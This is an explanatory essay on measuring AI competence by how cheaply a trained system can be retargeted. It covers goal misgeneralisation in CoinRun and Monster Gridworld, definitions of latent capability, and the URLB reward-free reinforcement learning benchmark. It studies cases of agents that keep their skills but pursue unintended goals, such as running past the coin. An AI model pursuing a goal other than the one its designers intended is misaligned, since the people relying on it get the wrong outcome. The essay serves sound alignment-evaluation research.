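# Retargetability as a test of competence: fine-tuning, prompting and unsupervised reinforcement learning

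## Why competence is hard to measure without naming a goal

A machine learning system that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and be using it for something else. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish these cases, so some researchers use retargeting to test competence, meaning what a system is able to do as distinct from what it does when left alone. Retargeting (or redirection) means changing a trained system so that it pursues a different objective. An objective is whatever rule scores the behaviour, such as a task, a points system or a grading scheme. The researchers measure how much data, further training or prompting the change takes. If a little is enough where an untrained system would need a great deal, the trained system probably had most of the skill already.

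The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun. In this video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Training shapes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Here the policy was a neural network that took in the pixels on the screen. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. Training lasted 200 million time steps and covered 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall.

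Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran, jumped and dodged capably, but it kept heading for the right-hand end of the level, usually past the coin, so its reward was low.

That low reward does not by itself show what went wrong, because an agent that could no longer jump in unfamiliar levels would also have missed the coin. To tell the cases apart, Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and an agent that missed the coin but reached the end of the level as a case of goal misgeneralisation, their term for keeping one's skills in a new setting but using them for an unintended goal. To make that count, they first had to name the other goal, "reach the end of the level", and score the agent on it. Anyone watching an agent play CoinRun can guess that goal, but in most systems nobody can be as sure of guessing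 correctly.

Even in CoinRun, guessing the agent's goal takes some work. An agent that runs to the end of a level might be trying to move right, or to reach the wall that the coin always stood beside. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and ran through it every time, which favours "move right". But the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. An observer who relied on the critic would therefore infer that the goal was to reach the wall, and would count running through it as a mistake.

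In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and, as a control, made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had mostly been collecting coins by bumping into them by chance. Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Those agents trained on the mixed levels from the start, so the result doesn't quite prove that the original agent was nearly able to fetch coins already. Nobody took the finished agent and measured how much retraining it would need to pursue the coin.

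### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

The CoinRun agent began with random weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and learned from a single reward. Language models are trained in more stages. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the basic recipe. Developers first pretrain a large network on a large dataset, using the data itself as the training signal. For text, the network typically learns to predict the next word. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training the same weights further on a new objective, in this case a reward learned from human judgements. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists four stages for current leading systems: pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement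 learning on tasks with checkable answers. Game-playing agents can also be pretrained, by exploring an environment before anyone supplies a reward.

A user can also redirect a language model without changing its weights, by writing an instruction or by putting a few worked examples in the input, which is called few-shot prompting. Skill and goal can be confused here too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer, 8. Gopher fails at adding 6 and 2 if it is marked on whether it answers at once, though it plainly can add them.

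The distinction matters in practice because the right remedy depends on which fault the system has. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and one that scores them. Better predictions help if the agent fails because it predicts poorly, but they make matters worse if the scoring part is biased, since the agent then plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome. Other remedies target the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that, in grid-worlds, training methods that pick environments by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score, were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly varied environments.

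### What behaviour leaves open

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed splitting a system's reliability in new situations into two quantities, roughly capability and alignment with the intended objective, but conceded that there was no obvious way to measure either. A single measure of reliability is easy to get by comparing the system's scores in familiar and new situations, but measuring the two quantities separately requires deciding how much of a score reflects capability and how much reflects alignment.

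Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot separate an agent's goal from its competence. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns π.

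Applied to CoinRun, their construction gives three readings of the same play:

- The agent has no goal at all (R is zero everywhere), and its planner outputs these button presses whatever the reward.
- The agent is flawless at getting what it is after, because R pays 1 for exactly the actions it takes and 0 for all others.
- The agent is after the reverse of that, and its planner reliably picks the worst action available.

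All three pairs fit every frame of every level. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, these degenerate pairs are among the simplest, since each needs little beyond the policy itself. The sensible pair, which gives the agent recognisable aims and weaknesses, takes more code, and a pair with the opposite reward takes about as much as the sensible one. The argument depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined, and Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as semi-formal. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the algebra is not specific to humans. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be learned from watching the agent.

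Langosco and colleagues explicitly include a list of candidate goals in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. They compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either a goal-directed agent produced it by pursuing a reward function from the list, or a "device" did, meaning an arbitrary rule linking observations to actions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent gets low reward and the first explanation fits its path better. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid, where the candidate goals were the accessible squares. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 0.07 to paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. So the method works where someone can write down all the candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally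 hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

In a comment on Mikulik's post, a reader under the name William_S suggested measuring competence by inferring a reward function from what the system does in the new setting, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do as well on that reward. The more steps it needs, the more competent the original system was. This is an early version of measuring skill by how much training it takes to acquire, but it still begins by inferring a goal, the step that Armstrong and Mindermann's result undermines. Another commenter on *2-D Robustness* pointed out that people can experiment on a system as well as observe it, and can often use fine-tuning or prompting to find out whether a failure is one of capability or of objective.

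Retargeting a system by retraining it reveals something that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot learn from the policy, even knowing it perfectly. Two maze-runners might move identically in every maze they will meet, one because it has stored a route for each maze and the other because it works routes out from a map. If the exit moves, the stored routes are useless, whereas the map-reader may need only the new location. Redirecting them therefore takes different amounts of effort, even though they behaved identically. This test also requires an assumption about how much effort counts as little.

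### Two definitions of "capable"

The earlier of the two definitions behind the test comes from the 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing language model. Beth Barnes, who worked on it, restated the definition in a call for research on evaluating alignment. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task X if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform X. It is enough to show that somebody can get the model to do X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, by "model surgery" (direct edits to the network), or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities without adding new ones. It is also enough to show that the model can do another task Y that is known to require X.

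These conditions are sufficient but not claimed to be necessary, so a failed attempt to bring out a skill does not prove its absence. Barnes suggests that the part of a model that solves X might feed its planning but have no connection to its output, much as people use knowledge they cannot put into words. Fine-tuning might then never bring out X. In the discussion of the post, one reader objected to the condition about Y, arguing that nobody can know from outside a model that Y requires X, since the model may achieve Y without isolating X. Barnes agreed that the condition needs some assumptions about the model's internals.

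The definition restricts data because a large network can learn almost any learnable task with enough training, so without a limit every network would count as capable of everything. But the definition also requires that the technique add no new capabilities, which is circular because "capability" is the term being defined. A commenter on Barnes's post, discussing when fine-tuning reveals what a model already knew, concedes that there is no precise criterion for "minimal" fine-tuning.

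Shah and colleagues adopted the idea but changed the measure. They define a model as capable of task X in setting Y if it can be tuned to perform X well in Y quickly, relative to learning X from scratch. Tuning may again be prompting or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They call the definition provisional and hope for a better one.

Each part of this definition has a purpose. The tuning need only be possible, so a model can have a capability it never shows, which is how we want to describe the CoinRun agent's ability to seek coins. Philosophers would call this a conditional analysis of ability. The definition specifies "in setting Y" because skills can depend on the setting, as when an agent jumps perfectly in familiar levels but falls into every pit in new ones. "Well" sets a standard of performance, without which collecting a single coin by luck would count. The comparison with learning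 from scratch avoids crediting the agent's training when a task is simply easy to learn. If a blank network learns to walk to the nearest wall in a thousand steps, and the CoinRun agent also takes a thousand, the agent's training has contributed nothing to that task.

The two yardsticks can give different results. Suppose a language model pretrained on hundreds of billions of words learns to sort lists after fine-tuning on 50,000 examples. That is tiny compared with the pretraining data, so it easily meets the data limit in the Codex definition. But suppose an untrained network of the same design also learns to sort from those 50,000 examples. Then, by Shah and colleagues' comparison, the pretrained model had no special capability for sorting. Their yardstick seems better to me for this purpose, because the size of the pretraining set has no fixed relation to the difficulty of the task.

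More recently, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defined a capability as behaviour whose average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (nudging the network's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A skill that appears after fine-tuning on ten examples therefore counts as absent by this definition, although Shah and colleagues would count it as present.

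### Monster Gridworld

Shah and colleagues define a goal in the same terms. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well with no further tuning. Goals in this sense are capabilities the model displays without being tuned further, and it can have several at once. The definition does not require the network to represent an aim or have a desire. Goal misgeneralisation then has three conditions, all of which apply in the new setting: the model is capable of the intended task, its behaviour is not consistent with that task, and its behaviour is consistent with some other task. Langosco and colleagues' definition lacks the first condition. Shah and colleagues add it because a model that could not do what its designers intended has failed in capability, whatever else it may be doing.

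Their Monster Gridworld illustrates the definition. An agent moves on a 14-by-14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple is worth 1 point. The agent loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields are worth no points themselves. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

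Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, training each agent for at least 3 billion steps in total, and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so in short episodes an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only while there is danger. In the 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed every monster, after which the two preferences lead to different actions. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields they didn't need and gathered fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. They did shift somewhat towards apples, so their behaviour fell between the two preferences. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

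This can be called a wrong goal rather than a missing skill because the agent visibly has all the relevant capabilities, which Shah and colleagues list as collecting apples, collecting shields and dodging monsters. They contrast it with an agent whose task is to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When they turned that agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which they class as a loss of capability.

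I think the classification of Monster Gridworld is probably right, but it rests on observing the agent, and the definition requires tuning it. The agent trained on short episodes had seen few boards without monsters. Perhaps it had never learned to treat such a board as a different situation, and telling situations apart is a skill. The Codex paper's account of misalignment likewise requires that the model be able to distinguish cases where the user wants one output from cases where the user wants another. A retargeting run would measure how much retraining the agent needs. It would continue the agent's training on 200-step episodes, count the steps until the agent gathered apples as fast as agents trained on 200-step episodes from the start, and compare that count with the steps a new agent needs. The upside-down case needs the same test. The stuck agent may well recover after a little retraining,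 in which case it had been capable all along by Shah and colleagues' own definition.

### What a retargeting test has to fix

The run just described has five parts: a starting system, one or more new objectives, an adaptation method, a target score or a budget, and a from-scratch baseline. The adaptation method is the procedure that redirects the system, and what it consumes on the way is the adaptation cost, counted in examples, environment steps, changed weights or bits of information. In its simplest form the result is a ratio:

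cost for the trained system ÷ cost for an untrained system,

with the objective, the method and the target score the same above and below the line. A ratio near 1 means that earlier training did nothing for the new task. A ratio near 0 means that it did nearly everything, and a ratio above 1 that it got in the way. Change any of the five parts and the ratio may change with it.

The tuning method matters most visibly in a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant that books flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features (price, number of stops, and whether any leg is at night), and its learned weights make it pick expensive night flights for a customer who dislikes both. To say what the assistant is capable of, Shah and colleagues have to decide what counts as quick tuning. They call the question "thorny" and stipulate that one may set the three weights by hand.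 The assistant is then capable of finding the cheapest or the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because no setting of the three weights expresses that goal. If the tuner may also add a fourth feature, the assistant becomes capable of this too, although only the permitted tuning has changed.

To measure competence, a retargeting test needs new objectives on which the old behaviour scores badly, and preferably several, since success on one may be due to its overlap with the old goal. Brown and Young trained agents to fetch an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, retrained copies of them on a second object for 3 million steps, and then offered every agent pairs of objects to see which it chose. Preferences from the first stage outlasted the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal did not have. Where the two goals shared a feature,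 the agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new one. So an agent that has learned to fetch red crosses, and whose new target is a black cross, may score well by chasing crosses as before, and would need little retraining because its behaviour hardly had to change.

The same experiment shows why a description of the starting system needs to include its training history. When two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the training stages could considerably change an agent's final preferences, so two agents that went through the same stages in different orders are different starting points.

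An experimenter can fix a score and measure the resources needed to reach it, or fix a budget and measure the score. Brown and Young in effect did the latter, with 3 million steps per stage. The two methods can rank systems differently, because a small budget favours a system that improves quickly and then stalls over one that starts slowly but ends higher.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have a straightforward baseline, which is to train the same network in the same way from random weights. This baseline doesn't work for prompting. An untrained network responds to any prompt with noise, however long the prompt is, so the denominator is infinite and the ratio is zero whenever a trained model succeeds. Shah and colleagues count prompting as a form of tuning, but for prompting, the effort they call "from scratch" has to be measured with some other method, which means comparing words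 in a prompt with steps of training.

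## Reward-free pretraining and the cost of fine-tuning in reinforcement learning

Simulated agents suit a retargeting test well because they can first practise in their environment without a task, and an untrained copy of the same network provides the from-scratch baseline. Researchers call the practice stage reward-free or unsupervised pretraining. Most of them want agents that learn new tasks quickly, as pretrained language models do, and are not particularly interested in distinguishing an agent's skill from its goal. But their benchmarks still measure how much training an agent needs to adapt to a new task.

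Much of the later work builds on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021). The first scores were poor, and agents of a different design beat them within about a year. Those first scores are still instructive because the natural conclusion in 2021, that the agents had gained little from pretraining, proved only partly right.

### How URLB works

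The benchmark sets four tasks for each of three simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of physics environments. Walker is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane and has to stand, walk, run or flip. Quadruped has four legs, moves in three dimensions, and has to stand, walk, run or jump. Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, has to reach one of four positions.

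In the first stage, an agent moves its body for up to 2 million steps without any task reward, using a reward it computes from what it observes. Laskin and colleagues saved copies of each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. In the second stage, they took a saved copy, emptied its store of past experience, and trained it for 100,000 steps on one task with that task's reward. They did this for all 12 tasks with eight pretraining methods and ten random seeds, once with agents that receive the body's exact coordinates ("states") and once with agents that receive camera images ("pixels"). The study took about 8,000 runs.

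All eight methods use the same learning algorithm, which trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic learns to estimate future reward by adjusting each estimate towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next step. The actor shifts towards actions with high estimates. Both networks continue training in the second stage, with the task reward replacing the self-generated one. The methods differ only in the self-generated reward, so differences in their scores should be due to that reward.

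URLB therefore fixes fine-tuning at 100,000 steps and measures the score the agent reaches. Laskin and colleagues divide this score by that of an agent trained on the task itself for 2 million steps, which they treat as an expert. They count the benchmark as solved when a pretrained agent gets close to 100 per cent, which would mean nearly matching the expert with a twentieth of the training steps on the task. As a baseline, they also trained randomly initialised networks on each task for 100,000 steps, but the headline percentage doesn't take those results into account.

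### Three families of self-generated reward

In the formulas below, z is the agent's observation (or, for images, a compressed encoding of it), a is its action and t is the time step.

Some methods reward **prediction error**. The agent trains a model g to predict its next observation, and its reward grows with the model's mistake:

r ∝ ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) draws the agent towards whatever it cannot yet predict. A known drawback is that a source of pure noise, such as a television showing static, stays unpredictable and so keeps attracting the agent. A variant called Disagreement trains five models and rewards the variance among their predictions, which shrinks once the agent has explored the noise thoroughly. Random Network Distillation (RND) has the agent predict the output of a fixed random network instead of the next observation.

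Other methods reward **state entropy**, which is high when an agent spreads its visits evenly over the situations it can reach. Active Pre-Training (APT) estimates this from the distance between the current observation and its K nearest neighbours in a random sample of past ones:

r ∝ Σⱼ log ‖zₜ − zⱼ‖, for j = 1, …, K

The agent gets a larger reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. ProtoRL works the same way but measures distance to cluster centres.

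**Skill discovery** gives the agent an extra input w, a label that stands for a skill. In the best-known method, DIAYN, w is one of 16 labels chosen at random. A separate network q tries to guess the label from what it observes of the agent, and the reward is high when the guess is right:

r ∝ log q(w | zₜ) + constant

The agent does well by behaving in a recognisably different way for each label. It maximises the mutual information I(z; w) = H(w) − H(w | z), where H(w) is the uncertainty about the label and H(w | z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. The benchmark's other skill-discovery methods are SMM and APS, and APS adds APT's entropy reward.

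### The 2021 results as evidence about competence

None of the eight methods solved the benchmark. The best ones reached between 40 and 70 per cent of the expert's score. These percentages depend on an arbitrary budget and include whatever a blank network would have learned in the same time, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that an agent is 60 per cent competent. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) lists expert scores for the 12 tasks. Dividing the untrained agents' scores on states by these expert scores gives an average of about 49 per cent. On pixels, the untrained agents averaged just under 18 per cent.

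Laskin and colleagues found that random initialisation was competitive with most of the methods when agents learned from states. By Shah and colleagues' definition, which compares tuning with learning from scratch, most of the pretrained agents had no special capability for these tasks. But this result is an average over 12 tasks, and individual tasks differed. At quadruped walking, the randomly initialised agent scored 229, the agent pretrained with RND 826, and the agent pretrained with ICM 143. When the arm had to reach the top left, the randomly initialised agent scored 116 and the RND agent 111. RND pretraining therefore saved a great deal of training on the quadruped but none on the arm.

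Untrained agents fell further behind pretrained ones on pixels than on states, and most pretrained agents also lost between 20 and 50 per cent of their performance when moved from states to pixels. Laskin and colleagues conclude that learning to represent images is an important part of pretraining. An agent that adapts quickly from images may therefore have learned to move, or it may have learned to recognise its own body in the images, which would help equally with every task. Running the same task on states removes most of the perceptual problem, so it mainly tests movement.

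Laskin and colleagues were most worried by their finding that longer pretraining often didn't help. They plotted 18 curves of final score against length of pretraining, each averaged over the methods in one family and the tasks for one body. In 9 of the 18, more pretraining brought no improvement or made the score worse. Individual scores differed sharply between bodies. As RND pretraining grew from 100,000 steps to 2 million, the score for quadruped walking rose from 229 to 826, while the score for reaching the bottom right with the arm fell from 161 to 100, below the untrained agent's 117.

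A ratio above 1, meaning that a pretrained agent learns more slowly than one starting from scratch, is hard to explain as a simple lack of skill. The agent may have forgotten something useful, but it may also have acquired habits that fine-tuning must first undo. After 2 million steps of seeking novelty, its actor heads for unusual positions and its critic assigns them high value. Similarly, if someone retrained the CoinRun agent to fetch coins, its old preference for running right would slow its learning even if it jumped perfectly. The amount of fine-tuning an agent needs therefore depends partly on how hard it is to dislodge the old objective, and URLB alone can't separate this from missing skill.

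Skill-discovery methods lagged behind both other families, even though skill discovery provably gives the best starting policy under one idealised measure of the difficulty of adapting. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill spaces were too small. Many popular simulators end an episode when the body falls over, which gives the agent a hint that it should stay upright. URLB's episodes have a fixed length, so an agent can spend a whole episode on the floor. When there are only a few skills, the easiest way to make them distinguishable is to lie on the ground in different postures. If that is what happened, the agents' difficulty in adapting was an accurate sign that they were bad at walking, although they had become good at holding distinct postures on the ground.

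The lag varied, however. After only 100,000 steps of pretraining, APS scored 664 at quadruped walking, while no other method passed 265. Laskin and colleagues also thought the tuning procedure might be at fault, especially for agents that take a skill as input, and predicted that fast adaptation would need new ways of fine-tuning.

### Pretraining a world model

Rajeswar and colleagues tested a different kind of agent, based on DreamerV2, on the pixel version of the benchmark. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed representation of the environment will change after each action. The actor and critic then train on sequences generated by the model, so the agent needs fewer steps in the real environment.

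Their argument for this design is that a world model remains useful when the reward changes, because it stores knowledge of the environment separately from any reward. How a leg responds to a motor command, for example, is the same for every task. In the 2021 agents, the actor, the critic and the image encoder were all trained using the self-generated reward, which disappears when fine-tuning begins.

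They also changed the tuning procedure in two ways. First, they always kept the pretrained world model and discarded the pretrained critic, because the critic's estimates were for a reward that no longer applied. They kept the actor for Walker and Quadruped, where the task rewards nearly every movement, and discarded it for the arm, where reward comes only near the target. Second, they added planning with a method called Dyna-MPC. Before each action, the agent simulates many possible action sequences, some drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and some from its actor. It uses its reward predictor and critic to estimate each sequence's return, refits the distribution to the best sequences, and repeats the process several times.

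Their full method scored 93.59 per cent. They also tested less complete versions:

| Agent | Pretraining reward | Fine-tuning | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, no world model | none | standard | 17.66 |
| DreamerV2, world model | none | standard | 28.16 |
| DrQ-v2 | Disagreement | standard | 39.0 |
| DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | standard | 76.59 |
| DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | chosen parts kept | 83.07 |
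| DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | chosen parts kept, with planning | 88.86 |
| DreamerV2 | Latent Bayesian Surprise | chosen parts kept, with planning | 93.59 |

Plan2Explore is an adaptation of Disagreement to agents with a world model. Latent Bayesian Surprise rewards observations that greatly change the model's beliefs.

*EUCLID* (2022) solved the state version of the benchmark at about the same time. It also pretrains a model of the environment and plans with it during fine-tuning, and it reports a score of 104.0 per cent of the expert's. An ordinary agent without pretraining needed about twenty times as much data to do as well.

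### Was it the agents or the tuning?

In the table, the full method of Rajeswar and colleagues scores about 55 points higher than the best 2021 method, and the gap can be roughly divided among three changes. Switching to an agent with a world model, while keeping nearly the same exploration reward, came with a gain of 38 points. Changing only the fine-tuning, for agents with the same Plan2Explore pretraining, added 12. The final change of exploration reward added 5.

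Those 38 points are the hardest to assign. A world model makes learning more efficient even without pretraining, as the rise from 17.66 to 28.16 shows. But pretraining added about 21 points to the agent without a world model and about 48 to the agent with one. Both had 2 million steps of similarly motivated exploration, so the 2021 agents probably had adequate experience, but their networks kept too little of it in a reusable form. In that sense, most of the failure was due to the pretrained agents. Making the changes in a different order would divide the points somewhat differently, since an agent can't plan without a model, for example.

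The 12-point difference is more of a problem for measuring competence by adaptation cost, because the same pretraining scores 77 per cent under one tuning procedure and 89 per cent under another. Rajeswar and colleagues then tested carrying over different parts of agents that had pretrained with many different exploration rewards. Keeping the world model helped most, while keeping the critic consistently made results worse. Keeping the actor helped a little on Walker and a great deal on Quadruped, but it hurt results on the arm, perhaps because an actor that has learned to travel far from its starting position keeps overshooting a nearby target. URLB's standard procedure carries over both actor and critic on every task. This may well explain why long pretraining hurt the 2021 agents on the arm, although these tests used Dreamer agents and so do not establish it.

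Some of the training an agent needs to adapt to a new task has nothing to do with skill. Under URLB's rules, an agent has to discover the new reward by trial and error. Rajeswar and colleagues departed from this rule and let some agents learn to predict the task reward during pretraining. This made little difference on Walker and Quadruped, but it gave an advantage on the arm. An agent that can already move its arm anywhere still needs many attempts to find out where the reward is, and these attempts add to its count of environment steps.

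Yet the agents' knowledge did have gaps. Agents that knew the reward and planned with their pretrained world model, without fine-tuning, beat a Dreamer agent trained from scratch on the task for 100,000 steps, but fell well short of the fine-tuned agents. Rajeswar and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed the world model's predictions. The greater the change, the worse the original model did at planning compared with the tuned one (a correlation of −0.62). So part of the 100,000 steps of fine-tuning taught the agent facts about its body and surroundings that it had not learned in 2 million steps of pretraining.

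The benchmark also favors world models, as Rajeswar and colleagues acknowledge, because the environment hardly changes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They therefore took agents pretrained on normal bodies and fine-tuned them on bodies with delays, noise and altered mechanics. With mild and moderate disturbances on Quadruped, 100,000 steps of fine-tuning gave better results than 1 million steps of training from scratch. Fine-tuning thus took less than a tenth as many steps to reach the same score, even though some of what the agent had learned was no longer true.

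Pretraining without rewards can work as well as pretraining with them. *Future-conditioned Unsupervised Pretraining for Decision Transformer* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) pretrained a network on recorded behaviour with the rewards removed. The network learned to predict an agent's actions from a summary of what the agent did afterwards. During fine-tuning, it learned which futures brought high reward and sampled from those. It matched or beat a similar network pretrained with rewards, and the benefit was clearest where the recorded behaviour was poor.

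The form of a policy can also limit how much of an agent's exploration it retains. *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares where agents went while exploring mazes with the paths their final policies took. Agents trained with RND had covered much of the maze, but their policies kept close to a single path. The usual policy outputs one preferred action with some noise around it, so it can't represent two different good routes at once. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a diffusion policy, which builds an action by removing noise in several steps and can represent many alternatives. The diffusion policy also needed its own fine-tuning method. With RND as the only exploration reward, the new agent beat ordinary RND on all four Quadruped tasks. But a richer policy does not guarantee more efficient fine-tuning. The full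 version, with an extra exploration reward, did worse than RND at making Walker run (272 against 348).

Agents with a repertoire of skills must also find the skill that suits the new task. They commonly pick skills at random during fine-tuning. In *AMPED*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a selector alongside the policy to choose a skill at each step. This raised their total score over the 12 tasks from 6,415 to 6,612, about 3 per cent, with most of the gain on Quadruped and a slight loss on Walker. Random choice therefore seems to explain only a little of why skill-discovery methods lagged, at least for agents like these.

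Cho and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost of choosing. Let δ be the smallest difference between the situations that any two skills lead to, and ε the difference between the desired behaviour and the nearest skill. If Δ = δ − 2ε is positive, a selector finds the nearest skill with probability at least 1 − η after

n ≥ (2/Δ²)(S log 2 + log H − log η)

sample runs, where S is the number of possible states and H is the length of a run. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs required. A varied repertoire therefore makes redirection cheaper, provided that one of the skills is close to what the task needs. The proof assumes that the selector sees runs of the desired behaviour itself. An agent that has only a reward to go on would first have to find that behaviour.

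### Reruns and successors since 2025

By its own standard, URLB has had little room for improvement since 2022, when scores reached 104 per cent on states and 93.59 per cent on pixels. Researchers still use it to compare exploration rewards, usually on states and with agents that have no world model, which score lower. Cho and colleagues reran eight methods with ten seeds and the same tuning for all. AMPED, without its selector, had the highest total at 6,415. APT, one of the eight methods in the original 2021 benchmark, came within 1 per cent of it at 6,362. Agents without pretraining totalled 4,243. Divided by the expert scores that Rajeswar and colleagues list, these come to about 77, 75 and 53 per cent. DIAYN still did worse than no pretraining, with a total of 3,747, but BeCL, a newer skill-discovery method, overtook RND.

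The reruns also show that the same method can score very differently in different studies. Cho and colleagues ran APT with the official URLB code, and their four Quadruped scores for it add up to 2,767, compared with 1,857 for Laskin and colleagues. RND was well ahead of APT on Quadruped in 2021 but behind it in 2025. Cho and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores of another method, CeSD, with its original code and settings, and attribute this mainly to large variation between seeds. METRA was designed for agents that learn from images, and when Cho and colleagues rebuilt it for states, it scored far below the untrained agents. Such a low score may reflect a poor match between method and setting more than a general weakness in the agents.

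Researchers continue to propose new exploration rewards. *SEMDICE* (2025) reports that an improved way of maximising state entropy leads to faster adaptation on URLB than earlier entropy and prediction-error methods. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) keeps URLB's fine-tuning algorithm but moves it to environments with discrete actions.

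Other recent work fine-tunes agents for much longer. A budget of 100,000 steps is too small to show whether pretraining gives an agent a lasting advantage or only a quick start. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) pretrains agents on goals they set themselves, then fine-tunes them for up to 1 billion steps on 2,048 environments. These agents stayed ahead of both untrained agents and agents pretrained with DIAYN throughout fine-tuning. They were also ahead at the 20th percentile of scores, so the advantage was not confined to the easier environments.

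*InDRiVE* (2025) applies reward-free pretraining to simulated driving and tests the agents in towns they have not seen, which addresses the complaint that URLB's environment never changes. It normally freezes the model of the environment during fine-tuning, so any success has to rely on what that model learned in pretraining.

Papers also measure the amount of training in different units. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) counts updates to the network instead of steps in the environment, with 1 million for pretraining and 500,000 for fine-tuning on most tasks. It averages the results from three points late in fine-tuning, whereas Ying and colleagues report the return of the best policy. An unstable agent looks more competent when judged by its best policy, since that measure ignores whether the agent sustains its performance. Agents that accept a new reward as an input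 need no tuning steps, although *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) cautions against expecting their policies to be optimal for a given task.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) goes furthest with the separation that Rajeswar and colleagues began. After pretraining, it keeps the world model and the stored experience but trains a new actor, critic and reward predictor from scratch. Because no policy or value estimates carry over, the amount of training needed to adapt mostly reflects what the agent had learned about its environment. In control tasks with body-state inputs, the pretrained models supported behaviour that matched or nearly matched that of an agent trained on the task, even before any adaptation. When the agent does adapt, some of its head start may come from the stored experience rather than the model.

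## A mathematical account of adaptation cost across unknown rewards

URLB's designers chose its 12 tasks, and the agents might have ranked differently on another 12. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied adaptation without choosing any tasks. They proved that skill discovery finds the starting behaviour with the lowest adaptation cost when the reward is not known in advance, provided that the agent adapts in a certain idealised way. Adaptation cost, as they define it, can be calculated by hand in small cases.

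### Policies as points in a polytope

Eysenbach and colleagues describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its state distribution is

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the reward depends only on the state, these shares determine the policy's score, which is Σ ρ(s) r(s), the reward in each state times the share of time spent there.

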